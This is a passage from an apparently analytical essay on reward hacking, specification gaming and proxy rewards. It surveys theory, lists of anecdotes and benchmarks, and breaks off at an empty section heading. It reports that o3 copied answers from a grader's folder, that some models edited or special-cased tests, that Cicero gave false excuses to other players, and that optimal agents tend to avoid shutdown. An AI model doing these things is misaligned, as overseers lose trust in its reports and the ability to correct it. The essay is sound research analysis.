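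A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. The definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, including behaviour that scores poorly on the proxy but that the designer would love. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work weight disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them. Search hardness could affect such a measure, because the environment and the learner both affect which policies training encounters.

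### The angle between two rewards

The yes-or-no definition does not distinguish a slightly wrong proxy from a terrible one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference between the proxy and the true reward as an angle. Goodhart's law is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each policy is then a point, and a reward is a direction in which value increases. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

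The angle between two rewards is the angle between these directions, after removing any part that doesn't affect how policies compare. It is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the choice among ten actions, the cosine of the angle equals the correlation in the table, so a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees.

If training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the intended value also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually training reaches a face of the solid and has to continue along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the intended value. Training can change direction many times like this, and at each turn the intended value may start to fall. This risk is greater when the angle is larger.

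The ten actions are enough to produce this rise and fall. Suppose again that action 10 is worth nothing to the designer, and that the agent chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta i}$, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation of the proxy. The average proxy reward rises throughout as $\beta$ increases. The average intended reward is 4.5 at $\beta = 0$, where the agent chooses uniformly at random. It rises to about 5.0 at $\beta = 0.25$, then falls to 3.1 at $\beta = 1$ and approaches zero as $\beta$ grows.

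Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 30,400 computer-generated cases, including gridworlds, branching trees and environments with random transitions. The intended reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them.

Karwowski and colleagues also tested directly whether the size of the environment matters. Starting from random environments with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions, they varied one property at a time and measured how far the intended reward fell from its peak. The number of states had no significant effect, even when they repeated the test with larger environments. The number of actions had a correlation of −0.06 with the size of the drop, so more actions went with slightly smaller drops. This effect is tiny, though they call it surprisingly significant. The correlation was 0.07 for the discount factor, which controls how heavily later rewards count, and 0.29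 for the angle between the rewards.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the independence claim, but it covers a special case. The experimenters generated the reward pairs at random, so the proxies had no particular reason to get worse in larger environments, as human-designed proxies might. The environments were also small enough to solve by direct calculation, which rules out capability failures but means the experiment never tested a hard search. Although the angle predicted better than any measure of size, it explained only about 8 percent of the variation.

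Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before the intended value can start to fall. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It requires an upper limit on the angle, and an engineer can estimate that limit only by knowing something about the intended reward. If the true angle is larger than the limit, the rule no longer guarantees that training will stop in time.

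### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

The angle takes every possible policy into account, but designers usually have a narrower range of behaviour in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because people driving normally have shorter journeys when average speed is higher. In *Correlated Proxies*, an AI system that controlled some of the cars optimised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

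*Correlated Proxies* measures the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward over the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. It defines reward hacking as optimising a positively correlated proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the base policy. This definition is more lenient than Skalse and colleagues'. If the proxy gives action 10 a reward of 10 but its true reward is 8, switching from action 9 to action 10 raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable by their standard. *Correlated Proxies* would not count the switch as hacking, because 8 is more than the 5.3 that a base policy of random choice would earn.

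The main theorem limits how much can go wrong:

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in the proxy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. The theorem doesn't apply to policies that do things the base policy never does.

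In the example where action 10 is worthless, suppose the base policy picks action 10 only 1 percent of the time and the other nine 11 percent of the time each. The correlation is then high, at 0.93, but switching to a policy that always picks action 10 still lowers the true reward from 4.95 to zero. That policy has a $\chi^2$ of 99, for which the theorem allows a drop of up to 5.1 points. A policy that always picks action 9 has a $\chi^2$ of only 8.1. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.3 points for this policy, and the actual gain is 4.05.

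The formula also shows how the size of an environment could matter. If the base policy chooses uniformly among $b$ actions, always picking one of them gives a $\chi^2$ of $b - 1$, so more actions leave more room for the true reward to fall. But $\chi^2$ is multiplied by $1 - r^2$, so with a perfectly correlated proxy the number of actions doesn't matter. This matches the conditional claim, in which search measures matter only in combination with proxy quality. The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss of true reward, so the actual loss may be smaller.

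*Correlated Proxies* tested the definition in five environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, an insulin-dosing simulator, language model training on human preferences, and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The tomato robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's. In the gridworld, the true reward fell from 5.86 to 2.35.

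The same failure occurred in a tiny environment and in four with large or infinite numbers of states. These results don't show how often it occurs, because the researchers chose environments where they expected reward hacking.

The horizon did affect which safeguard worked. Developers of language models commonly penalise a model for choosing actions that differ from the base policy's. In the insulin simulator, this penalty did not improve on the base policy. Each slightly lower dose looks almost normal, but over many steps these doses push the patient's glucose far out of the healthy range. Penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which records the states reached as well as the actions, did improve on the base policy. The two penalties are equivalent in a one-step task.

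### If complex tasks get worse proxies

The two-rewards proof rules out certainty, not correlation. Suppose designers write a bad proxy for 5 percent of small tasks and 40 percent of large ones, and every bad proxy causes a failure. Knowing the size of a task would then change a sensible estimate of the risk from 5 percent to 40 percent, even though size makes no difference once the quality of the proxy is known. In symbols, with $h$ for search hardness and $q$ for the quality of the proxy,

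$$P(\text{failure} \mid h) = \sum_q P(\text{failure} \mid q, h)\, P(q \mid h).$$

The proof does not constrain $P(q \mid h)$, which describes how good designers' proxies are for tasks of a given hardness. Karwowski and colleagues' experiment gives no information about it either, because it used randomly generated rewards.

There are reasons to expect a link. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. One reason is that sophisticated rewards must refer to abstract concepts, such as whether a goal has been met. Another is that a reward learned from data may be badly wrong along just one of many dimensions, which is enough for an agent to exploit.

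But a correlation of this kind comes from how people write rewards, and it could change if they got better at writing them. It also has exceptions, such as Go, which has a vast search space and a perfect proxy. To test whether search hardness has any effect of its own, an experimenter would have to make the search harder while keeping the proxy's error the same.

### What most rewards have in common

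A different reply is that we can learn something about what agents will do from the environment alone, whatever their reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the *power* of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. It is calculated by averaging how well an optimal agent would do from that state under many randomly drawn rewards. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

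The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" rewards, meaning most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to outcomes. In a version of the ten-action example, action 1 switches the agent off and each of the others leads to a different place where it can stay. For any ten different rewards, shutdown gets the highest one in only a tenth of the possible assignments. The optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. With a hundred outcomes, it would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of assignments.

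Turner and colleagues' general result covers more complicated environments. Suppose that swapping some states for others turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, and that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then the larger set is optimal for at least as many reward assignments as the smaller. Optimal agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, since a switched-off agent has only one possible long-run outcome. In Pac-Man, for example, most rewards make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

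The result requires a finite environment, an agent that knows exactly what state it is in, and an optimal policy. The environment must have the right symmetry, which irregular randomness can destroy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent optimizes only its long-run average reward.

An action that leads to less power can still be the better choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of random rewards.

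This doesn't contradict the two-rewards proof, because the theorem predicts behaviour, and whether that behaviour is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. A Pac-Man player wants to stay alive. Staying alive becomes an alignment failure only if we also assume that people want to be able to switch the agent off. That assumption is reasonable for many real systems, and designers can know this much about the intended reward without writing it out in full. The environment's structure could then help predict this failure.

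Critics usually object that real agents are not optimal policies for random rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards and that learned policies are rarely optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the theorems, notes that Turner has also argued that trained policies don't optimise reward at all. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the broader claim that agents with very different goals will seek power, and concludes that no leading defence of that claim establishes it strongly enough to support fears of human disempowerment.

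*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to close part of this gap. It assumes that the agent has learned one of the goals for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal, and that each of these goals is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the power-seeking results can apply to the trained agent in new situations. But if training favours some of these goals over others, counting them no longer gives the right probabilities.

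Even if the theorems carry over to trained agents, the structure they depend on is not the same as search hardness. Turner and colleagues conjecture that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives to seek power, but one of their own examples shows how a hard search could weaken the incentive. An agent with an astronomical number of actions can go left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a first final state, one leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform random rewards, an optimal agent has more power on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for that agent the right offers only one outcome and a power of 1/2, and going left keeps more options open.

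## Do collections of failures track environment complexity?

If designers write worse proxies for complex tasks, alignment failures should be more common in complex environments. Krakovna and colleagues expect something like this, because designers can't think through every detail of a very complex task and so are more likely to assume something false. Researchers have published three well-known collections of surprising behaviour by AI systems since 2018, and an obvious test is whether the failures in them come mostly from large environments.

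### Three overlapping collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 by merging several older lists. It began with 30 examples, and anyone could submit more through an online form. Krakovna decided whether each submission was specification gaming or just a surprising solution. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the list, has 62, the newest from 2021. Goal misgeneralization, the failure in CoinRun, has a separate list.

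The quality of the evidence varies. Most entries cite a research paper, but one cites a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back. Another cites a Hacker News comment about an image classifier that worked out the correct labels from where files were stored on a hard drive.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from the people who ran the experiments. Digital evolution is a search method that copies candidate solutions, changes the copies at random, and keeps the ones that score best. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors. The collection includes failures, solutions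 that were better than anyone expected, and solutions that resemble ones found in nature.

In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues made a similar collection for the rest of machine learning. Ten of their 26 anecdotes come from published papers, interviews and blog posts, and the other 16 are newly documented, mostly in the words of the scientists involved. They also contacted the researchers behind some of the published stories to check or add details. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten someone, because they wanted behaviour that surprised people who were studying something else.

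The three collections are not independent samples. Lehman and Clune worked on both sets of anecdotes, and Krakovna co-authored the 2026 set. Of the 62 entries in the copy of Krakovna's list, 14 credit Lehman and colleagues, and another six cover cases that Dharna and colleagues also describe.

Details can also change as a story spreads. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, but OpenAI trained its agent using Universe, the company's software for training and measuring agents. The difference matters to anyone working out how many actions the agent could choose from.

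### Ten cases

The collections cover a wide range of tasks and rewards. In CoastRunners, OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward and assumed it would reflect progress in the race. The layout of the course mattered too. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places.

Agents found a similar loop in the strategy game StarCraft II. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of battles in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. They gave the agents points for damaging enemy units' health or shields. One of the game's alien races has shields that grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing off these enemies.

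The falling creatures date back to 1994, when the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual animals made of blocks, scoring them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but tall, rigid bodies evolved that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep going. To prevent this, he had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

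A 2004 entry in Krakovna's list describes a robot that could turn left, turn right or move forward, and was rewarded for staying on a track. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track round a bend.

Sometimes the reward comes from a judge instead of a formula. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot claw to grasp objects by repeatedly showing people two video clips and asking which was closer to success. People saw the scene from only one angle, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

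The judge can also be another program. PAIRED is a training method in which a generator designs tasks for two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which should encourage tasks that are hard but possible. In a robotics version, the generator controlled the physical forces on each agent. It increased its reward by applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist, which did not create useful challenges. The researchers never fully established how the generator distinguished the two agents.

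CycleGAN is a neural network method for translating between two kinds of image. In one experiment, it had to turn an aerial photo into a street map and then reconstruct the photo from the map. A plain map doesn't contain enough detail for this, so the network encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. For example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photo even though that part of the map looked solid grey.

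Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* and tried to encourage exploration by rewarding it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent left its starting room but stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing "new" screens. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

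The last two cases come from digital evolution. GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list. In a 1997 class competition, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player learned to open with a move extremely far away. Storing a board big enough to include the move made its opponents run out of memory and crash, which forfeited the match.

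| Case | Actions per step | Horizon | Source of reward | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Unstated | Unstated | The game's score | Targets pay again each time they reappear |
| StarCraft II shields | Unstated | Unstated | Points for damage | Shields grow back |
| Robot claw | Unstated | Unstated | People comparing video clips | Only one camera angle |
| PAIRED generator | Continuous forces | Unstated | Gap between two agents' scores | The generator can handicap one agent |
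| CycleGAN maps | Undefined | Undefined | Match between original and reconstructed images | The map can carry hidden data |
| Pokémon flowers | Unstated | Tens of thousands of actions or more | Novelty of the screen | Animations count as new |
| Falling creatures | Continuous joint forces | Ten simulated seconds | Average speed over the ground | Falling counts as travel |
| Sorting program | Undefined | Undefined | Number of tests passed | An empty list counts as sorted |
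| Infinite tic-tac-toe | Unlimited | Unstated | Wins against other programs | Opponents can run out of memory |
| Line-following robot | 3 | Unstated | Staying on the track | Reversing counts as following |

The collections give a source of reward and a flaw for every case, but they give a finite number of actions for only one case and a fixed episode length for only one. Some of the missing figures must exist in the original code, but others have no clear meaning. CycleGAN converts a whole image at once, so it takes no actions. GenProg edits whole programs, so counting the possible edits would describe the search method rather than the task. When the actions are continuous forces, their number depends on how finely one divides them.

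In StarCraft, the branching factor depends on whether one counts the choices of a single unit or of the whole army. With five units that each have ten actions, it could be 10 or 100,000.

Even complete figures could be misleading, because they would describe the whole environment rather than the part the exploit uses. *Pokémon Red* can take tens of thousands of actions before the first major reward, but the agent got stuck in the starting town. The tic-tac-toe player's exploit took only one move.

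In another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Feldt expected this to take many generations because the problem seemed difficult, but evolution produced programs with nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The programs applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

A single task can contain two search problems, finding the intended solution and finding an exploit. They have the same branching factor and horizon but may differ greatly in difficulty. Lehman and colleagues think that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, but this isn't always true. In the dungeon game NetHack, a more capable agent found an exploit that earlier agents had missed.

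The type of flaw is easier to code than the size of the task, but it isn't fully objective either. In other StarCraft experiments, which gave no points for damage, the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. The game was the same, but a different reward led to a different exploit. Dharna and colleagues classify this exploit as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing what happens at the boundary. If the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

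### Vast games with an exact way to win

AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus both mastered vast games without exploiting loopholes in the scoring. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017. Players can bet any amount up to all their chips, so the number of possible games is enormous. But the money a player wins measures success exactly, as winning does in Go.

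Libratus and AlphaGo both astonished experts. Noam Brown, who led the Libratus project, recalls that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. Go players learn to make moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Experts in both games later learned from the programs' play.

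However, an exact winning condition does not guarantee good behaviour. The tic-tac-toe competition had one too, and even more possible moves than Go. Unlike AlphaGo, which could win only by playing Go, the tic-tac-toe player could win by crashing its opponents' software.

Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move. If it used a full-size board, its branching factor was almost the same as AlphaGo's, so the size of the game can't explain why AlphaGo became a champion while the reimplementation only passed. But the entry is a single sentence and doesn't explain why passing scored well. It might describe a programming mistake or a capability failure rather than specification gaming.

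Whether a behaviour counts as a failure can depend on who is judging. Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers made it send only messages that matched its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, noticed that Cicero often stopped replying when it was about to do something another player would dislike. In the next round, it would often apologise for not having seen that player's message in time.

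This excuse was false, but it worked surprisingly well. Dharna and colleagues cite Cicero as an example of superhuman performance. Someone who wanted an honest player as well as a winning one could reasonably count it as a failure. Diplomacy has an exact winning condition, but that condition defines success only if winning is all the designers want.

### Small grids that produce failures

Anecdotes depend on somebody noticing that a system has done the wrong thing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds the check into the environment. It presents nine gridworlds, each with at most 10 by 10 cells, four actions and 100 steps per episode. Every gridworld has a reward that the agent receives and a *performance function* that the agent never sees. The performance function scores what the designers actually want, so it is an explicit version of the intended reward.

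In five of the gridworlds, the reward and the performance function differ. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on these five, A2C and Rainbow, which were both recent at the time. A2C adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, which learns Q-values. They ran each algorithm 20 times in each gridworld, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

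| Gridworld | Gap between reward and performance | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3 points, even without a lap | Both moved back and forth |
| Tomato watering | The reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket over the head makes them all look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Side effects | The reward ignores whether a box ends up stuck against a wall or in a corner | Both ignored where the box went |
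| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points only if a supervisor is present | Both took it when the supervisor was absent |
| Off-switch | A button disables a mechanism that stops the agent half the time | A2C pressed the button and Rainbow did not |

The boat race copies the video game CoastRunners on a small track. It keeps the reward that an agent can collect repeatedly without finishing, and the same failure occurs. This comparison comes closer than any pair of anecdotes to changing the size of an environment while keeping the flaw in its reward. But it is only one comparison, and Leike and colleagues designed the small version to reproduce the failure.

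The off-switch result shows that the learner can matter even when the environment and both rewards stay the same. Theory had predicted that algorithms like Rainbow would be indifferent to interruptions. But the result depended on a small code change that made Rainbow learn from the action it took during an interruption instead of the one it had chosen.

In the other four gridworlds, the reward and the performance function are the same, so a low score can't be specification gaming. In one of them, the agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge. After training, Leike and colleagues moved the bridge by one cell. Rainbow then scored an average of −72.5 and A2C −78.5, although reaching the goal is worth 50 points. The agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. This behaviour looks like a capability failure.

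These results prove that alignment failures can occur in small environments. They don't show how often, because Leike and colleagues chose gridworlds to illustrate known problems and expected the algorithms to fail. The researchers also warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

A more recent gridworld shows how an agent can come to prefer an exploit. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) put a cleaning robot in a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The robot has 40 steps and six actions: moving in each of four directions, vacuuming, and covering dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

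Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The first covered all the dirt and finished with an average proxy score of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The second delivered dirt to the bin and finished with an average proxy score of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. The proxy gave the robot almost no reason to prefer either policy. But covering dirt takes one action once the robot is there, while delivering it takes a sequence of moves that random exploration is much less likely to find.

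Osei then trained a DQN agent on the proxy for 500 episodes, with small bonuses for approaching its next target. In the final test, the agent scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, covering two patches of dirt and delivering none.

Another agent received a penalty for covering dirt or for still carrying some when the episode ended. It also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes. It again scored 23 on the proxy, but its true reward was 2 and it never used a rug. Osei concludes that the agent no longer used either exploit. But its final run incurred one penalty without covering any dirt, so it must have ended the episode still carrying some.

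The experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the demonstrations and the longer training, and it tested both agents on a single layout. But it suggests that search hardness could matter when an exploit and the intended behaviour earn about the same proxy reward, because the agent may learn whichever is easier to find. The outcome would then depend on how hard one is to find compared with the other, not on how large the environment is.

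Whether these environments are small depends on the measure. Osei's gridworld has at most about 4,000 distinct states, ignoring the step count, but its six actions and 40 steps allow about $10^{31}$ action sequences. A gridworld from Leike and colleagues, with four actions and 100 steps, allows about $10^{60}$. Both exceed the $10^{20}$ move sequences for a typical Rubik's Cube solution, although the cube has far more positions than Osei's gridworld has states.

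### The missing denominator

Even with every missing number recovered and an agreed measure of size, the collections would still not show whether failures are more common in large environments. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of environments in which people trained a system and checked what it did. The collections include only some of the failures and give no information about the total number of such environments.

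The collection is unlikely to include environments where nothing went wrong, because Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached researchers who had already told them such stories. AlphaGo and Libratus are in the collection because their success was surprising, so they don't represent ordinary successes.

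Many failures are also missing from the collections. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and run the experiment again. Failures that people remember and repeat are more likely to reach a collection. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced Krakovna's list, notes that the list received a number of new submissions after it attracted attention. The list's growth therefore partly reflects how many people have heard of it.

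Krakovna's list has no consistent rule for what counts as one failure. Three of the tricks that Sims's creatures discovered have separate entries, while four tricks that agents found in a hide-and-seek game share one.

A simple formula shows how much these omissions could matter. If researchers train systems in $N$ environments, a fraction $p$ of them produce an alignment failure, and a fraction $q$ of those failures reach the collection, then the number of entries is

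$$n = N \times p \times q.$$

Suppose a collection has 40 cases from short-horizon environments and 10 from long-horizon ones. These counts alone don't show that short-horizon environments are more prone to failure. The table gives three invented scenarios that would all produce this collection.

| Invented scenario | Horizon | Environments ($N$) | Failures ($Np$) | Share that reach the collection ($q$) | Entries ($n$) | Failure rate ($p$) |
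|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 2,000 | 40 | 100% | 40 | 2% |
| A | Long | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| B | Short | 400 | 40 | 100% | 40 | 10% |
| B | Long | 400 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 2.5% |
| C | Short | 1,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 | 10% |
| C | Long | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% |

The same collection of failures could arise in three different scenarios. In scenario A, long environments produce failures five times as often as short ones, but researchers train in far fewer of them, perhaps because they cost more to run. In scenario B, short environments produce failures four times as often as long ones. In scenario C, the rates are equal, but failures in long environments are less likely to reach the collection.

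Nobody knows which scenario is closest to the truth. Researchers probably train more agents in short environments that take little compute, which would make the collections understate the failure rate in long ones. Reporting could bias the collections in either direction. Anyone watching a ten-second simulation will see a creature fall over, while an exploit that lasts a few seconds in a long game might go unnoticed. But a strange strategy in a famous game may be more likely to be reported, because the game has a large audience and the strategy makes a better story.

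More anecdotes wouldn't solve this problem, because we still wouldn't know how many environments had no failure. Karwowski and colleagues' computer-generated cases include those without failures, so they give a failure rate, but not one for rewards that people wrote.

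## Do more available actions or stronger optimisation make failure more likely?

The most direct test is to change the number of actions an agent has and nothing else. Karwowski and colleagues did this with between 2 and 16 actions and found the tiny negative correlation described earlier. On their fitted line, going from 2 actions to 16 shrinks the fall in intended reward by about 0.0015, on a scale where the worst and best policies are 1 apart. But the rewards in this experiment depended only on which state the agent reached next, and adding actions added no new states, so an extra action was just another way to reach the same states. In a real system, a new action can make new outcomes possible.

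### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies by hand. They trained agents on these proxies in four environments: a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator in which the agent sets restrictions, a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin, and the Atari flying and shooting game Riverraid. They tracked the intended reward as the agents became more capable.

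| Environment | Intended reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did the intended reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
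| Pandemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Same | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Low cost to the patient | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |

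The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases. The type of flaw seems to matter. The reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and in four of the five where the proxy measured the wrong things or measured them in too small an area. Nine cases are too few to be sure of this. We also can't use them to estimate how often ordinary proxies fail, because the researchers made all nine proxies flawed on purpose.

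The traffic proxy based on average speed shows how a sudden fall can happen. The agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway, and simulated human drivers control the other cars. Agents with small neural networks merged, but agents with larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, much as the traffic system in *Correlated Proxies* did.

An example with invented numbers shows why the proxy rewards this. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 24 metres per second and take about 42 seconds each, and the average speed of all 20 cars rises to 22.8 metres per second. But if the stopped car takes 300 seconds to finish its journey, the average commute rises from 50 seconds to almost 55. The stopped car's speed can't fall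 below zero, which limits how much it can lower the average speed, but its commute time can grow without limit.

The small networks could also have stopped the car, since they had the same actions, horizon and proxy as the large ones. No measure based on those three things could therefore have distinguished the agents that merged from those that didn't. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues call such thresholds *phase transitions*, because the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively rather than getting gradually worse.

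Besides increasing network size, they made agents more capable through longer training, less noisy observations and finer control over actions. Finer control is the closest of the four to a larger branching factor. It left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the intended reward, which counts against the independence claim. However, finer control makes actions more precise as well as more numerous, and an exploit may need the precision, so the result doesn't show that the number of actions caused the drop.

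### Which actions, not how many

A larger action set always gives the agent more to search through, and may also give it an unintended way to score. We can separate these effects in the corridor from the first section, where the agent has ten steps to reach a coin worth one point.

Suppose the designer adds eight actions that do nothing. The branching factor rises from 2 to 10, and the worst-case bound on learning rises from 5,120 steps to 50 billion. Random play reaches the coin in 0.8 percent of episodes instead of 23 percent. But the agent can still score only by reaching the coin, so the extra actions can cause a capability failure but not an alignment failure.

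Now suppose the designer adds one action, a button that increases the score by one point. The worst-case bound rises only to 295,250 steps. But pressing the button ten times earns ten points, more than any policy that collects the coin. An agent that optimises the proxy well will therefore never collect the coin, a failure that the eight other actions did not cause.

Language-model agents can usually run any command on a computer, so their action set is enormous, and researchers can add or remove a single exploit without noticeably changing its size. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as finding certain records in a large log file. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a folder that belonged to the grading program and copied the answers from it, which took two commands, compared with about eight for the honest method. When Thaman removed the folder,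 o3 solved the task honestly. Closing off exploits in this way across the benchmark cut the rate of cheating by 88 percent without reducing the models' success.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed programming tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also made the models worse at the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them avoided this loss, but stopped only some of the cheating. It worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Other models used more varied methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

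A larger action set can even make cheating rarer. Zhong and colleagues gave models the extra option of stopping to ask for human help if the task looked impossible. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. They also found that giving models a fuller set of tools increased cheating on the larger software tasks, which they suspect is because the models' training mostly used such tools. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* creates its exploits by adding file tools to ordinary games. So adding actions can increase cheating, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the actions do.

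### How hard can a proxy be pushed?

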